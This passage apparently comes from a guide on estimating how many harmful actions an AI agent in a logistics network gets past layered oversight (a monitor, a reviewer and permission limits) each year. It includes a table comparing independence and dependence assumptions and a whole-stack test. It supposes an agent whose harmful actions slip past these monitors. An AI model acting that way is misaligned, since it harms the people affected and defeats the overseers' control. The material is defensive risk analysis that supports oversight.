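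5. Test the assembled stack. If the 95 percent upper limit from the test is below the result under full dependence, use it as the top of the range.
6. Repeat the calculation with low and high values of p, and state the worst loss that a shared fault could cause in one episode alongside the yearly average.

The table applies these steps to the logistics network, with p between 0.0005 and 0.002.

| Basis for the joint miss rate | J | Harmful actions a year at p = 0.0005 | At p = 0.001 | At p = 0.002 |
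|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 0.002 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitor and reviewer counted as one layer | 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full dependence | 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Upper limit after 3 joint misses in 1,500 whole-stack tests | 0.0052 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Before the whole-stack test, the estimate ranges from 1 to 200 harmful actions a year. Most of that range comes from not knowing how often the layers fail together, since the uncertainty in p accounts for only a factor of four. The test lowers the upper end to about 10, even though it found three joint misses. If the test actions were realistic, the planning figure of 5 to 20 from step 4 looks too cautious.

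If the miss rates come from small tests, the operator should use their upper limits for the top of the range. A monitor that missed 20 of 200 test actions could have a true miss rate of 15 percent. If the permission limit's miss rate were equally uncertain and the two layers were fully dependent, the top of the range at p = 0.001 would be 150 harmful actions a year instead of 100.

The operator needs to update the range after replacing the agent's model, rewriting the monitor's instructions or giving the agent new permissions. The 1,500 tests measured the network as it was at the time, and even a change that improves one layer can alter which actions get past the others.
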